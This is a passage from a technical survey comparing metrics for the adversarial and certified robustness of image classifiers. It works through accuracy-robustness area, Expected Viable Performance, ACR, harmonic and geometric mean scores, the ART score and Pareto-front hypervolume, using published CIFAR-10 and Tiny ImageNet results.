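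| Adversarial hypervolume | confidence under attack | 0 to a fixed budget | attacks |

*Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (Woods, Chen and Teuscher, 2019) measures the **accuracy-robustness area**, which is the area between a model's accuracy curve and the accuracy of a naive classifier (10% on CIFAR-10). The paper sets no upper limit on perturbation size, so the result does not depend on an arbitrary cutoff. It expresses perturbation size as root-mean-squared error, the $\ell_2$ length of the perturbation divided by the square root of the number of pixel values.

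If accuracy falls in a straight line from its clean value $A$ to the naive value $N$ at size $S$, the area is that of a triangle, $\tfrac{1}{2}S(A-N)$. Woods and colleagues compared an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which had 90.9% clean accuracy and an $S$ of about 0.03, with one of their own, which had 68.4% clean accuracy and an $S$ of about 0.07. The first scored 0.0124 and the second 0.0197. By the triangle formula, a network with perfect clean accuracy and an $S$ of 0.03 would score only 0.0135, so the first network could not have caught up by improving its clean accuracy alone. The accuracy curves cross at about 0.013, a change that Woods and colleagues say people generally cannot see, and for smaller perturbations the lower-scoring network is more accurate.

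They also quote an area of 0.0065 for the smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues. That figure appears to come from certified accuracy. If so, it is a lower bound being compared with two upper bounds, 0.0124 and 0.0197.

**Expected Viable Performance.** McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, objected that the accuracy-robustness area counts a classifier's accuracy even at perturbation sizes where it is too inaccurate to be useful. They give the example of a handwriting classifier for sorting post, which saves labour only if its error rate is at most 5%, so differences between classifiers with higher error rates don't matter.

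They start from the expected-value formula, with $a(s,\delta)$ for the accuracy of system $s$ at perturbation size $\delta$, and count accuracy as zero wherever it is below a viability threshold $\tau$:

$$R_\tau(s) = \int a(s,\delta)\,\mathbf{1}[a(s,\delta)\ge\tau]\,p(\delta)\,d\delta .$$

Without information about the attacker, they take $p$ to be uniform from 0 to a size $M$ at which none of the classifiers is viable any longer. The constant $1/M$ then has no effect on the ranking, and dropping it leaves

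$$\mathrm{EVP}(s;\tau) = \int_0^{D_\tau(s)} a(s,\delta)\,d\delta ,$$

where $D_\tau(s)$ is the size at which accuracy first falls below $\tau$. With $\tau = 0$ this would be the whole area under the curve. In practice they measure accuracy on a grid of sizes and add up trapezoids.

McCoppin and colleagues want users to set $\tau$ from the costs and benefits of the application. Their default depends on the number of classes $C$,

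$$\tau = \frac{1}{C} + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{1}{C}\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)},$$

which gives 75% for two classes, 25% for ten and 1.7% for a thousand. The last is a very weak requirement for anyone who means to use the classifier.

The threshold can reverse conclusions about robust training. With $\tau$ at 70% on CIFAR-10, a network adversarially trained at $\ell_2$ size 0.5 scored higher than networks trained at larger sizes. Training at larger sizes reduced accuracy on small perturbations, where the networks were viable, and raised it at sizes where accuracy was already below 70%. According to McCoppin and colleagues, this trade would have been a net gain in accuracy-robustness area.

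Their scores also show that the best model depends heavily on $\tau$. With the threshold above about 95%, an ordinarily trained network did best. Between 85% and 95%, a network trained at perturbation size 0.25 did best, and as the threshold fell further, the best networks were those trained at larger and larger sizes. A score like this is useful to someone who knows the accuracy they need, but it can't settle a disagreement about what that accuracy should be. The cut-off is also abrupt. With a 70% threshold, a model at 69.9% gets no credit, while one at 70.1% gets full credit. McCoppin and colleagues suggest softer thresholds as future work.

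**Adversarial hypervolume.** Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, average confidence instead of accuracy. They measure confidence by the margin between the probability the model gives the true class and the highest probability it gives any other class, counting negative margins as zero. For each image and perturbation size, they search for the perturbation that most reduces this margin. The adversarial hypervolume is the area under the curve of these worst-case margins against perturbation size, up to a fixed maximum, averaged over the test set. The name comes from the area measure for Pareto fronts, but the front here consists of attacks on one model rather than competing models.

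If every positive margin counted as 1, the area for an image would be its attacked radius, capped at the budget. Weighting by the margin therefore also rewards confidence. Guo and colleagues estimate the curve with a gradient attack at ten equally spaced perturbation sizes, up to 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm or 0.5 in the $\ell_2$ norm.

Guo and colleagues found a case where a higher hypervolume is misleading. They trained a small CIFAR-10 network with and without extra synthetic images. With them, it reached 90.15% clean accuracy, 54.70% accuracy under attack at 8/255, and a hypervolume of 0.4622. Without them, both accuracies were lower, at 86.60% and 40.84%, yet the hypervolume rose to 0.5626. Guo and colleagues suggest that the network trained without synthetic images was over-confident, and conclude that evaluations also need accuracy under attack.

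Recent papers still use such averages to measure robustness to attacks. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026) reports the area under the attacked accuracy curve for a classifier that learns from a stream of examples. Its grid of $\ell_\infty$ sizes starts at 0.05, so the average excludes clean accuracy, which the paper reports separately. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for systems that control simulated robots with a learned model of their surroundings, uses the area under the task performance curve, normalised because the systems differ in clean performance.

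### The same methods at three noise levels

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023) make the stronger claim that ACR captures both robustness and its trade-off with accuracy. They reason that raising the noise level σ gives some images larger radii but causes the model to misclassify others, which then count as zero, so a higher σ doesn't always raise ACR.

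The last step is correct. In Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the ACR of plain Gaussian training rises and then falls as noise increases, but the ACR of the other methods does not follow this pattern. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent, followed by ACR, for three of the seven methods. The last row is Sun and colleagues' modified form of Gaussian training.

| Method | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
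|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 81.3 / 0.486 | 68.7 / 0.562 | 51.5 / 0.534 |
| CAT-RS | 76.3 / 0.562 | 62.3 / 0.757 | 43.2 / 0.815 |
| Modified Gaussian | 76.6 / 0.564 | 59.3 / 0.760 | 42.0 / 0.844 |

For six of the seven methods, ACR rises and clean accuracy falls at each step in σ, so choosing σ by ACR would always select the model with the lowest clean accuracy of the three. On ImageNet, the same is true even of Gaussian training. The CIFAR-10 model with the highest ACR, 0.844, classifies 42.0% of unaltered images correctly, while the model with 76.6% clean accuracy has an ACR of 0.564.

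Smoothed radii are proportional to σ, so a base model that returns the right class equally often under the noise gets a certificate four times as large at σ = 1.0 as at σ = 0.25. This scaling explains most of the pattern. At σ = 0.25, radii cannot exceed about 0.95, so a model with 76.6% clean accuracy cannot have an ACR above 0.73. To match the σ = 1.0 model's ACR of 0.844, it would need at least 89% clean accuracy, even with the largest possible certificate on every correct answer. At σ = 1.0 the ceiling is 3.8, and the 42% of images that the model classifies correctly have a mean radius of about 2.0, compared with 0.74 for the σ = 0.25 model (both calculated from the table).

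More than half of the 0.844 comes from radii beyond 1.0, where the low-noise model has no certificates. Up to radius 1.0, the low-noise model has the larger area, about 0.56 against 0.37.

A perturbation of size 3.8 on CIFAR-10 amounts to shifting all 3,072 pixel values by about 17 steps. Suppose that attackers alter a fraction $q$ of the pictures, with sizes spread evenly from 0 to 3.8. The expected share of guaranteed correct answers is then $(1-q)$ times clean accuracy plus $q$ times ACR/3.8. The σ = 1.0 model has the higher expected share only if $q$ is above about 82%. ACR in effect sets $q$ to 100%, but few operators would expect every input to be attacked.

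Applying the cap or the viability threshold to the same three models changes the winner. Except for clean accuracy and ACR, the scores below are calculated with the trapezoidal rule from the certified accuracies that Sun and colleagues list at steps of 0.25. The capped scores are not normalised. Expected Viable Performance was designed for attacked accuracy, but the formula works equally well with certified accuracy.

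| Modified Gaussian | Clean accuracy (%) | ACR | ACR capped at 2.0 | ACR capped at 1.0 | EVP, τ = 25% | EVP, τ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 76.6 | 0.564 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| σ = 0.5 | 59.3 | 0.760 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| σ = 1.0 | 42.0 | 0.844 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0 |

Each of the three noise levels scores highest under some reasonable-looking version of the average. The σ = 0.5 model ranks first if perturbation size is capped at 2.0 or the accuracy threshold is 25%, and the σ = 0.25 model ranks first if the cap is 1.0 or the threshold is 50%. At the 50% threshold the σ = 1.0 model scores zero because its accuracy is below the threshold even on unaltered images. The averages respond to clean accuracy, as Nandi and colleagues say, but how strongly depends on the range of perturbation sizes and the threshold, neither of which plain ACR specifies.

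Nandi and colleagues do not compare methods by ACR alone. They warn that better robustness at lower clean accuracy may not be an overall improvement, and they propose tuning the noise until each method reaches a required clean accuracy, then comparing ACR. In one experiment, they changed the certification noise without retraining. For a model trained at σ = 0.25 with a penalty for inconsistent answers under noise, certifying at 0.30 raised ACR from 0.545 to 0.584 and lowered clean accuracy from 74.41% to 72.81%.

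## Combining clean accuracy and robustness in one score

The single-size rule leaves out clean accuracy, and plain ACR includes it only indirectly. Several research groups have therefore proposed scores that combine clean accuracy, $C$, with one measure of robustness, $R$, both in per cent. $R$ may be certified accuracy, attacked accuracy or normalised ACR.

### The case for a single number

An automatic tuning program uses the result of each training run to choose the next settings, and in its simplest form it needs one number to maximise. A developer who saves copies of a network during training (checkpoints) needs a rule for keeping one of them, since clean accuracy and robustness may peak at different times. Anyone who publishes a ranking has to put the methods in order. A tuning program can partly avoid the need for a single score by searching for good values of both accuracies at once,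 as Kaulen and colleagues did, but the search returns a front of models, and somebody still has to choose one to deploy.

A developer who chooses a model without a score still judges how much certified accuracy is worth relative to clean accuracy. Model C has 0.75 points more clean accuracy than B and 0.31 points less certified accuracy, so a developer who deploys C instead of B values one point of certified accuracy at no more than 2.42 points of clean accuracy. Model E has 1.13 points more clean accuracy than C and 0.70 points less certified accuracy, so choosing C over E implies a value of at least 1.61 points. A developer who writes down a score fixes this value before seeing the results, and other people can object to it.

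Kaulen and colleagues found that most papers on certified training don't disclose what objective they tuned for. Of the two whose objectives they report, Mao and colleagues maximised certified accuracy alone, and De Palma and colleagues maximised a sum of clean and certified accuracy.

The exchange rate of a score is the number of points of clean accuracy that it treats as equal to one point of robustness. For a score $S(C,R)$, a small loss of clean accuracy exactly offsets a small gain in robustness when the two changes leave $S$ the same, which gives

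$$\text{exchange rate} = \frac{\partial S/\partial R}{\partial S/\partial C}.$$

### Weighted sums and the share of inputs attacked

The simplest combined score is a weighted sum,

$$S_q = (1-q)\,C + q\,R .$$

Its exchange rate is $q/(1-q)$ everywhere on the front. With equal weights, $q = 0.5$ and the rate is 1.

If $R$ is certified accuracy at size $\epsilon$, the weights can be read as the shares of unaltered and altered inputs. Suppose an attacker alters a randomly chosen share $q$ of the inputs, each by at most $\epsilon$. The model is right on a fraction $C$ of the unaltered inputs and on at least a fraction $R$ of the altered ones, whatever the attacker does, so at least $(1-q)C + qR$ of its answers are correct. This is the expected share from the previous section, with probability $1-q$ on perturbation size zero and $q$ on size $\epsilon$.

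Equal weights therefore suit an operator who expects attacks on half of all inputs. They also suit one who expects far fewer attacks but considers errors under attack more serious. If an error under attack counts $k$ times as much as an ordinary one, the exchange rate becomes $kq/(1-q)$. At $q = 5\%$, it equals 1 when $k = 19$.

Among models A to E, E has the highest weighted sum when $q$ is below about 62%, C between 62% and 71%, B between 71% and 98%, and A above that (calculated from their accuracies). D is never the best. For an operator who expects attacks on a tenth of the inputs, E is therefore the best of the five, but a network from ordinary training would be better still. The ordinary network of Mao and colleagues has 91.27% clean accuracy, so even with zero certified accuracy it has a higher weighted sum than E for any $q$ below about 51%.

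A weighted sum is the wrong score, at any weight, for an operator whose attacker knows which pictures are vulnerable instead of choosing inputs at random. Such an attacker will target the pictures that the model gets right but cannot certify, which make up $C - R$ of the test set. If a share $q$ of the test set is attacked, the guaranteed accuracy is $C - q$ for $q$ up to $C - R$, and $R$ for larger $q$. Among the five models, E is best against this attacker for $q$ up to about 21%, and A is best for larger $q$.

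Researchers can also add losses instead of accuracies when tuning. De Palma and colleagues held out the last 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained on the rest with five values of the weight α for each perturbation size. They defined the best model as the one with the smallest sum of the ordinary loss and an upper bound on the worst-case loss on the held-out images. They computed the upper bound only on the first 100 images, running a complete verifier for 15 seconds on each comparison between two classes.

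A loss also depends on the network's confidence, so the model with the smallest sum of losses may not have the largest sum of accuracies. The rule did serve their purpose of testing whether a training loss closer to the worst-case loss gives a better model. The closest approximation did not always give the best model.

Tuning for the sum of clean and certified accuracy can give a similar total to tuning for certified accuracy alone. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues report an MTL-IBP model with 80.11% clean and 63.24% certified accuracy, a total of 143.35. Mao and colleagues' most robust model at that size has 78.82% and 64.41%, a total of 143.23. An equal-weight score barely separates the two, but an operator with a firm view of how much attacks matter would clearly prefer one.

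### The harmonic mean

The sum of clean and attacked accuracy can stay high when one of them falls close to zero. In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) took a CIFAR-10 network trained with standard adversarial training and attacked it with perturbations of 32/255, four times the size used in training. Its accuracy was 82.92% on clean inputs and 0.39% under attack, so the plain mean (half the sum) was 41.7, while the harmonic mean was 0.8.

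The harmonic mean is

$$H = \frac{2CR}{C+R}.$$

The harmonic mean of clean accuracy $C$ and robust accuracy $R$, $2CR/(C+R)$, has partial derivatives $2C^2/(C+R)^2$ with respect to $R$ and $2R^2/(C+R)^2$ with respect to $C$. A small gain in robust accuracy therefore raises the score as much as a gain in clean accuracy $(C/R)^2$ times as large. At 55% clean and 35% robust accuracy, this ratio is 2.47.

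Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness*, introduced the harmonic mean of clean accuracy and robust accuracy $R$ as the Harmonic Robustness Score. They wanted to compare network designs without any adversarial training, so their $R$ is accuracy under a PGD attack at 8/255. They chose the harmonic mean over the ordinary mean because it better reflects an extreme difference between the inputs. On CIFAR-10, a network designed by an automatic search had 97.92% clean and 3.22% attacked accuracy and scored 6.23. The best human-designed network had 94.74% and 26.21% and scored 41.06. Their ordinary means are much closer, at 50.6 and 60.5.

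At accuracies like these the exchange rate becomes enormous. For the human design it is about 13, and for the searched network about 925, more clean accuracy than any model has to give. Devaguptapu and colleagues also define a version with a parameter $\beta$ for users who care more about one accuracy,

$$H_\beta = \frac{(\beta^2+1)\,C R}{\beta^2 C + R},$$

and they set $\beta = 1$ because they had no preference between the two. The exchange rate of this version is $\beta^2 (C/R)^2$, so $\beta = 1$ is neutral only if the two accuracies are equal. At 55% and 35%, a rate of 1 requires $\beta = 0.64$.

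The same formula reappeared as the Natural-Robustness Ratio (NRR) in *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training* (Gowda, Zonooz and Arani, 2024). Gowda, Zonooz and Arani explain that a high NRR means a model does well on both accuracies, and that a low NRR suggests it favors one over the other. However, a low NRR is not a reliable sign of imbalance, because a model with 40% on both accuracies scores 40, while one with 90% and 30% scores 45.

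Papers on adversarial training now often report the NRR alongside the plain mean, for example *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) and *Robust Alignment* (2026). In both, $R$ is accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning.

The mean and the NRR, which is the harmonic mean of clean and attacked accuracy, can disagree about which method is best. Wang and colleagues collected published CIFAR-10 results for 18 adversarial training methods. DAJAT has the highest mean, with 85.71% clean and 52.48% attacked accuracy, while RiFT has the highest NRR, with 83.44% and 53.65%. Choosing RiFT over DAJAT loses 1.94 points of clean accuracy per point of robustness gained. The mean rises only when this loss is below 1 point, whereas the threshold for the harmonic mean is roughly 2.5, so the switch lowers the mean and raises the NRR. VFD, with 88.30%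 and 46.60%, ranks fifth by the mean and twelfth by the NRR.

In their own experiments, Wang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD, and *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* used the same kind of rule, so neither score was used to select checkpoints in these comparisons. This rule sensibly keeps AutoAttack out of model selection, but it selects the network that is most robust under PGD, which may not have the best trade-off.

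A third name, F1-robust, suggests the same formula, because the F1 score in statistics is a harmonic mean. *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (Levi and Kontorovich, 2023) takes F1-robust from an earlier paper as a balanced measure of clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. It reports a score of 0.710 for its own method, the highest of the seven it compares. But that method has 95.01% clean accuracy, and the harmonic mean of this with its 54.61% accuracy under PGD is 0.694, or 0.564 with its 40.08% under AutoAttack. F1-robust is therefore probably a related calculation with different inputs, and its values are not comparable with NRR values.

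Among the seven methods, Levi and Kontorovich's ranks second by harmonic mean when the score uses PGD accuracy, but last when it uses AutoAttack accuracy. A score that combines clean and attacked accuracy depends on the quality of the attack as much as attacked accuracy does on its own. Using certified accuracy instead avoids that problem.

### The geometric mean and the ART score

The Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff score (ART) is the one combined score here that its inventors designed for certificates. Nurlanov and colleagues define it as

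$$\mathrm{ART} = \sqrt{C \times \mathrm{ACR}},$$

with ACR in its capped and normalised form. For any geometric mean $\sqrt{CR}$, the partial derivatives are $\tfrac12\sqrt{C/R}$ with respect to $R$ and $\tfrac12\sqrt{R/C}$ with respect to $C$, so the exchange rate is $C/R$. A loss of 1% of the clean accuracy a model has cancels a gain of 1% of its robustness, whatever the levels.

| Score | Exchange rate | At $C=55$, $R=35$ | At $C=75$, $R=18$ |
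|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | $C/R$ | 1.57 | 4.17 |
| Harmonic mean | $(C/R)^2$ | 2.47 | 17.4 |

Each rate in the table corresponds to an attack share, the $q$ at which a weighted sum has the same rate. For the geometric mean, $q = C/(C+R)$, which is 61% at the first point and 81% at the second. For the harmonic mean, the shares are 71% and 95%. With either mean, the implied share rises as a model's robustness falls relative to its clean accuracy, but an operator's expectations about attackers should not depend on which model is under evaluation. These scores therefore make more sense as a way to penalise imbalance than as a forecast of how often attacks will occur.

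Nurlanov and colleagues give a different justification for ART. A radius has units, and the normalisation involves a constant, so the size of the ACR is partly arbitrary. Multiplying the ACR by any positive $c$ multiplies every model's ART by $\sqrt{c}$, so the ranking stays the same. They call this property homogeneity and regard it as the main advantage of the geometric mean over other averages.

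Adding clean accuracy, written as a fraction, to ACR ranks the three modified Gaussian models from the previous section differently depending on how the radius is scaled. With the radius unscaled, σ = 0.5 ranks first. Measuring the radius in steps on the 0–255 scale, which multiplies it by 255, puts σ = 1.0 first. Dividing it by 3.8, the largest radius possible at σ = 1.0, puts σ = 0.25 first. The geometric mean puts σ = 0.5 first in all three cases.

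The unit-independence argument covers rescaling the radii but not moving the cap. With a cap of 1.0 on the same three models, the σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0 models lose part of their area, and ART selects σ = 0.25. The argument also doesn't justify equal weights, because $C^{1-w}R^{w}$ gives a ranking that is independent of the units for every $w$ between 0 and 1, with an exchange rate of $\frac{w}{1-w}\cdot\frac{C}{R}$. Finally, it doesn't apply when $R$ is certified accuracy, since both inputs are then shares of the same test set and there is no unit to choose.

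### Scoring models A to E

The table applies the three scores to the five CIFAR-10 models, with certified accuracy at 8/255 as $R$. It shows three decimals only because two of the columns require them. The geometric mean here is not the ART score, which requires each model's ACR.

| Model | Clean (%) | Certified (%) | Mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50.98 | 35.35 | 43.165 | 42.452 | 41.750 |
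| B | 54.18 | 35.27 | 44.725 | 43.714 | 42.726 |
| C | 54.93 | 34.96 | 44.945 | 43.822 | 42.727 |
| D | 55.29 | 34.49 | 44.890 | 43.669 | 42.481 |
| E | 56.06 | 34.26 | 45.160 | 43.825 | 42.529 |

Model E has the highest mean and the highest geometric mean. Its geometric mean is 0.003 above C's, and C would have the higher one with one more certified image. C and B have the same harmonic mean to two decimals.

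The exchange rates explain the near-ties, because the clean accuracy gained in each move is almost exactly enough to offset the certified accuracy lost. Moving from C to E gains 1.61 points of clean accuracy for each certified point lost, and the geometric mean's exchange rate is 1.57 at C and 1.64 at E. Moving from B to C gains 2.42 points for each one lost, and the harmonic mean's rate is 2.36 at B and 2.47 at C.

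All three scores clearly rule out A, the model that the single-size rule would select. The choice among B, C and E depends on the formula, so differences in the third decimal of a score are little help to someone who has no reason to use an exchange rate of 1.5 rather than 2.5.

### Selection by ART in the ACERT experiments

Nurlanov and colleagues introduced ART alongside the training method Adaptive Certified Training (ACERT). Ordinary interval training uses the same perturbation size for every image. ACERT first finds the size up to which interval bounds certify each image, then computes the interval loss at that size, so that images the network can't yet protect don't distort training. The final loss combines the interval and clean losses using the weight κ, as in IBP.

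They varied κ for ACERT and for FastIBP, a version of IBP with a short training schedule, to trace a curve of clean accuracy against normalised ACR for each method. The 18% and 9% mentioned earlier come from these curves, at 75% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, at 38% clean accuracy, normalised ACR was 14% for ACERT and 7% for FastIBP.

They then used ART to choose one κ per method. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with a cap of 8.8/255 for ACR. The last two columns are calculated from their reported clean accuracy and certified accuracy at 8/255.

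| Model | Clean (%) | Normalised ACR (%) | ART | Certified at 8/255 (%) | Mean of clean and certified | Geometric mean of clean and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastIBP, κ = 0 | 48.94 | 41.23 | 44.91 | 34.97 | 42.0 | 41.4 |
| FastIBP, κ = 0.8 (chosen by ART) | 62.84 | 40.70 | 50.49 | 23.71 | 43.3 | 38.6 |
| ACERT, κ = 0 | 62.21 | 41.80 | 50.96 | 26.61 | 44.4 | 40.7 |
| ACERT, κ = 0.25 (chosen by ART) | 64.63 | 41.20 | 51.58 | 24.41 | 44.5 | 39.7 |

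For FastIBP, ART's choice looks excellent in the first three columns, gaining 13.9 points of clean accuracy and losing half a point of normalised ACR. At 8/255, however, certified accuracy falls by 11 points. The network certifies more images at small perturbation sizes and fewer at large ones, so the average barely changes. A geometric mean that uses certified accuracy instead of ACR ranks the untuned FastIBP model first of the four. An operator who expects attacks at 8/255 should not leave the choice of κ to ART, while one who thinks smaller perturbations are just as likely has good reason to.

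Nurlanov and colleagues acknowledge the loss at large perturbation sizes but argue that the field has concentrated on certified accuracy at a few such sizes and that the resulting models are often impractical. They add that some apparent progress may come from moving along an existing trade-off curve. They propose ART, with κ tuned, as a proxy for a method's whole front.

The best ART score is a rough proxy for how two methods compare. Both tuned models have about 63% to 65% clean accuracy, and ACERT's leads by 1.8 points of clean accuracy and 0.5 points of normalised ACR. The ACERT model is better on both measures, so its lead does not depend on ART, but the lead is far smaller than the twofold difference at 75% clean accuracy. A reader who saw only the two best ART scores, 51.58 and 50.49, would conclude that the methods are nearly equal.

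Nurlanov and colleagues published a version of the paper in 2024 at ECML PKDD, a European machine learning conference. In its abstract, they claim better trade-off curves and don't mention ART or any other combined score.

Choosing by ART would also never lead to the models in the 75% comparison. At 75% clean accuracy and 18% normalised ACR, ACERT has an ART score of 36.7, well below the chosen model's 51.58. At this point on the curve, one point of normalised ACR is worth 4.17 points of clean accuracy under ART, though it lengthens the average certificate by less than a tenth of a step on the 0–255 scale. Someone whose application needs 75% clean accuracy has to use the curve instead of ART.

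## Reporting the whole front and setting an accuracy floor

Each score in the previous section fixes an exchange rate between clean accuracy and robustness, so its ranking is of little use to someone who disagrees with that rate. Researchers can instead publish every undominated model and let users choose.

### The argument against a single score

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinarily trained ones. Bunzel lists the loss of clean accuracy beside accuracy under attack and does not combine them into one number (scalarization), because the trade-off has two dimensions and "any scalarization hides information".

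Readers who have both accuracies for every model can calculate a mean, a harmonic mean or a score proposed later, but they cannot recover the accuracies from a score alone. A mean of 45% could come from a model with 55% clean and 35% certified accuracy or from one with 85% and 5%, and hardly any application would suit both models.

Kaulen and colleagues make a similar case for certified training and compare methods over the whole trade-off so that users can look up the part that matches their requirements. The drawback is that fronts often cross, in which case no method is best overall.

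### Building a front

Kaulen and colleagues run the same procedure for each method on each benchmark, starting from a list of settings and a range for each. Ten settings apply to every method, including the learning rate and a factor between 1 and 2 by which the training perturbation size may exceed the test size. IBP adds two more, CROWN-IBP three, and SABR and MTL-IBP four each. The ranges are wide, but they can still exclude part of a front. The range for SABR's τ ends at 0.5, the value model C uses, so a higher τ might have given a more robust model.

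Each trial trains one network with one combination of settings and measures its two accuracies. The first ten trials use random settings. After that, the program fits a Gaussian process to each accuracy. This statistical model predicts the accuracy for untried settings, with an uncertainty for each prediction, and the program uses the predictions to pick the next combination. This method is called Bayesian optimisation, and it is common when each trial takes a lot of compute.

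To pick a combination, the program needs to know how much a new model would improve the front, and it measures this by hypervolume. A model dominates the rectangle between its own two accuracies and a reference point with lower values of both. The hypervolume of a front is the total area that its models' rectangles cover. If $M$ is the current front and $m_\lambda$ the pair of accuracies that settings $\lambda$ produce, the improvement is

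$$\mathrm{HVI}(\lambda) = \big(\mathrm{HV}(M \cup \{m_\lambda\}) - \mathrm{HV}(M)\big)\cdot \mathbf{1}[\lambda \text{ meets the minimum accuracies}] .$$

Suppose the front so far consists of the MTL-IBP models B and D, and the reference point is 40% clean and 25% certified accuracy. Model E would add an area of 7.13, because it extends the front by 0.77 points of clean accuracy over a height of 9.26 points. Model C would add only 0.35, because it fills a gap between B and D. The true accuracies are unknown before training, so the program averages the improvement over its predictions and trains the combination with the highest average. *Differentiable Expected Hypervolume Improvement for Parallel Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2020) accounts for minimums in this average by weighting the gain by the probability that the model meets them.

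The minimum accuracies are 60% clean and 40% certified for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 40% and 25% at 8/255, and 20% and 15% for Tiny ImageNet. Without them, the search would use trials on networks close to plain adversarial training, which have high clean accuracy and almost no certified accuracy. The published fronts therefore show only part of the full ones, and Kaulen and colleagues have already narrowed the user's choice slightly.

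The procedure runs a 100-trial search with each of three random seeds, in case one run gets stuck in a poor region, and pools the three fronts. Complete verification of all 300 networks would take too long, so the search computes certified accuracy with quick methods, using interval bounds first and then tighter bounds for the remaining inputs.

If the pooled front has more than five models, a clustering step removes near-duplicates. It groups models whose accuracies differ by less than 0.05 (evidently in percentage points) and merges groups that have members this close to each other. One randomly chosen model per group then undergoes complete verification, which determines the final front. At 8/255, the search took from 159 hours for IBP to 457 for CROWN-IBP, and verification took 202 to 518 hours per method.

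Varying only a method's main setting traces a front with less compute. Kaulen and colleagues tried 20 values of α between one millionth and 1 for MTL-IBP, with every other setting fixed at the values De Palma and colleagues published. Under quick verification, the joint search found better models at 2/255 and comparable ones at 8/255. The sweep needed 20 networks instead of 300, so it may be the better choice for an established method. But it relies on settings that experts have already tuned, which a new method doesn't have.

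### Which method suits which requirement

For each benchmark, Kaulen and colleagues pool the fronts of all four methods into a joint front. The table gives the clean and certified accuracy, in that order and in per cent, of the models at the two ends of each joint front.

| Benchmark | Methods on the joint front | Highest clean accuracy | Highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR, MTL-IBP | SABR, 83.10 / 60.03 | MTL-IBP, 79.10 / 64.61 |
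| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | all four | IBP, 62.20 / 28.33 | MTL-IBP, 51.87 / 35.74 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR, MTL-IBP | SABR, 42.27 / 23.13 | MTL-IBP, 39.75 / 30.67 |

At 2/255, SABR is the best choice for users who want high clean accuracy. MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy, but SABR's best is 64.49%, only 12 test images behind. IBP reaches at most 75.26% clean and 55.99% certified accuracy, so there is no reason to choose it on these two measures at this perturbation size. On Tiny ImageNet, SABR again leads on clean accuracy and MTL-IBP on certified accuracy, but the gap in certified accuracy is wider, with 30.67% for MTL-IBP and 28.86% for SABR.

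At perturbation size 8/255, IBP and CROWN-IBP supply the models at the high-clean-accuracy end of the front. Kaulen and colleagues call the differences between methods modest along the whole front. On MNIST at size 0.3, IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all contribute models to the front and are nearly indistinguishable. A single ranking of the four methods, averaged over benchmarks, would probably put IBP last and hide the one region where it is among the best available.

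A model can be on the front and still be a poor choice. On Tiny ImageNet, SABR's front includes both the model in the table and one with 42.10% clean and 27.42% certified accuracy. One of the two has 0.17 points more clean accuracy than the other but 4.29 points less certified accuracy. Publishing the front lets readers see such poor trade-offs.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms*, released 145 trained networks from the final fronts under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. The release includes a file listing each network's accuracies. The networks classify small benchmark images, so few people will deploy them, but other researchers can use them to measure things the original study left out. For example, verifying them at more perturbation sizes would give the certified accuracy curves that a normalised ACR or an ART score requires.

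### Hypervolume as a score for a method

A researcher can compare two methods by the hypervolumes of their fronts. *R2 v2* (2024), a paper on measures for comparing fronts, notes that hypervolume and measures built on it are the only ones known to be Pareto-compliant, meaning that a front that dominates another gets the better score. The scores in the previous section apply to one model at a time, so they can't provide this guarantee for whole fronts.

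Each point above the reference point stands for a pair of requirements, a minimum clean accuracy and a minimum certified accuracy, and a front covers the point if one of its models meets both. Hypervolume therefore measures how many of these pairs a method can satisfy, counting them all equally.

The reference point determines which requirements count, and when fronts cross, it can determine which one scores higher. The table compares models C and E from SABR with models B and D from MTL-IBP. The areas are calculated from the models' accuracies in per cent.

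| Reference point (clean, certified) | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1,959.1 | 1,949.2 |
| (40, 25) | 159.2 | 156.2 |
| (50, 33) | 11.09 | 11.14 |
| (53.99, 34.16) | 0.87 | 0.58 |

SABR leads when the reference point is (40, 25), the minimum clean and certified accuracies that Kaulen and colleagues set for this benchmark, but MTL-IBP leads at (50, 33). The difference comes from two thin strips of area. SABR's strip is 0.77 points wide, its advantage in best clean accuracy, and runs from the reference point up to 34.26% certified accuracy. MTL-IBP's strip is 0.31 points high, its advantage in best certified accuracy, and runs from the reference point across to 54.18% clean accuracy. Moving the reference point to (50, 33) removes 86% of SABR's strip but only 71% of MTL-IBP's. Even then, MTL-IBP's lead is tiny, and five more certified images for model E would reverse it.

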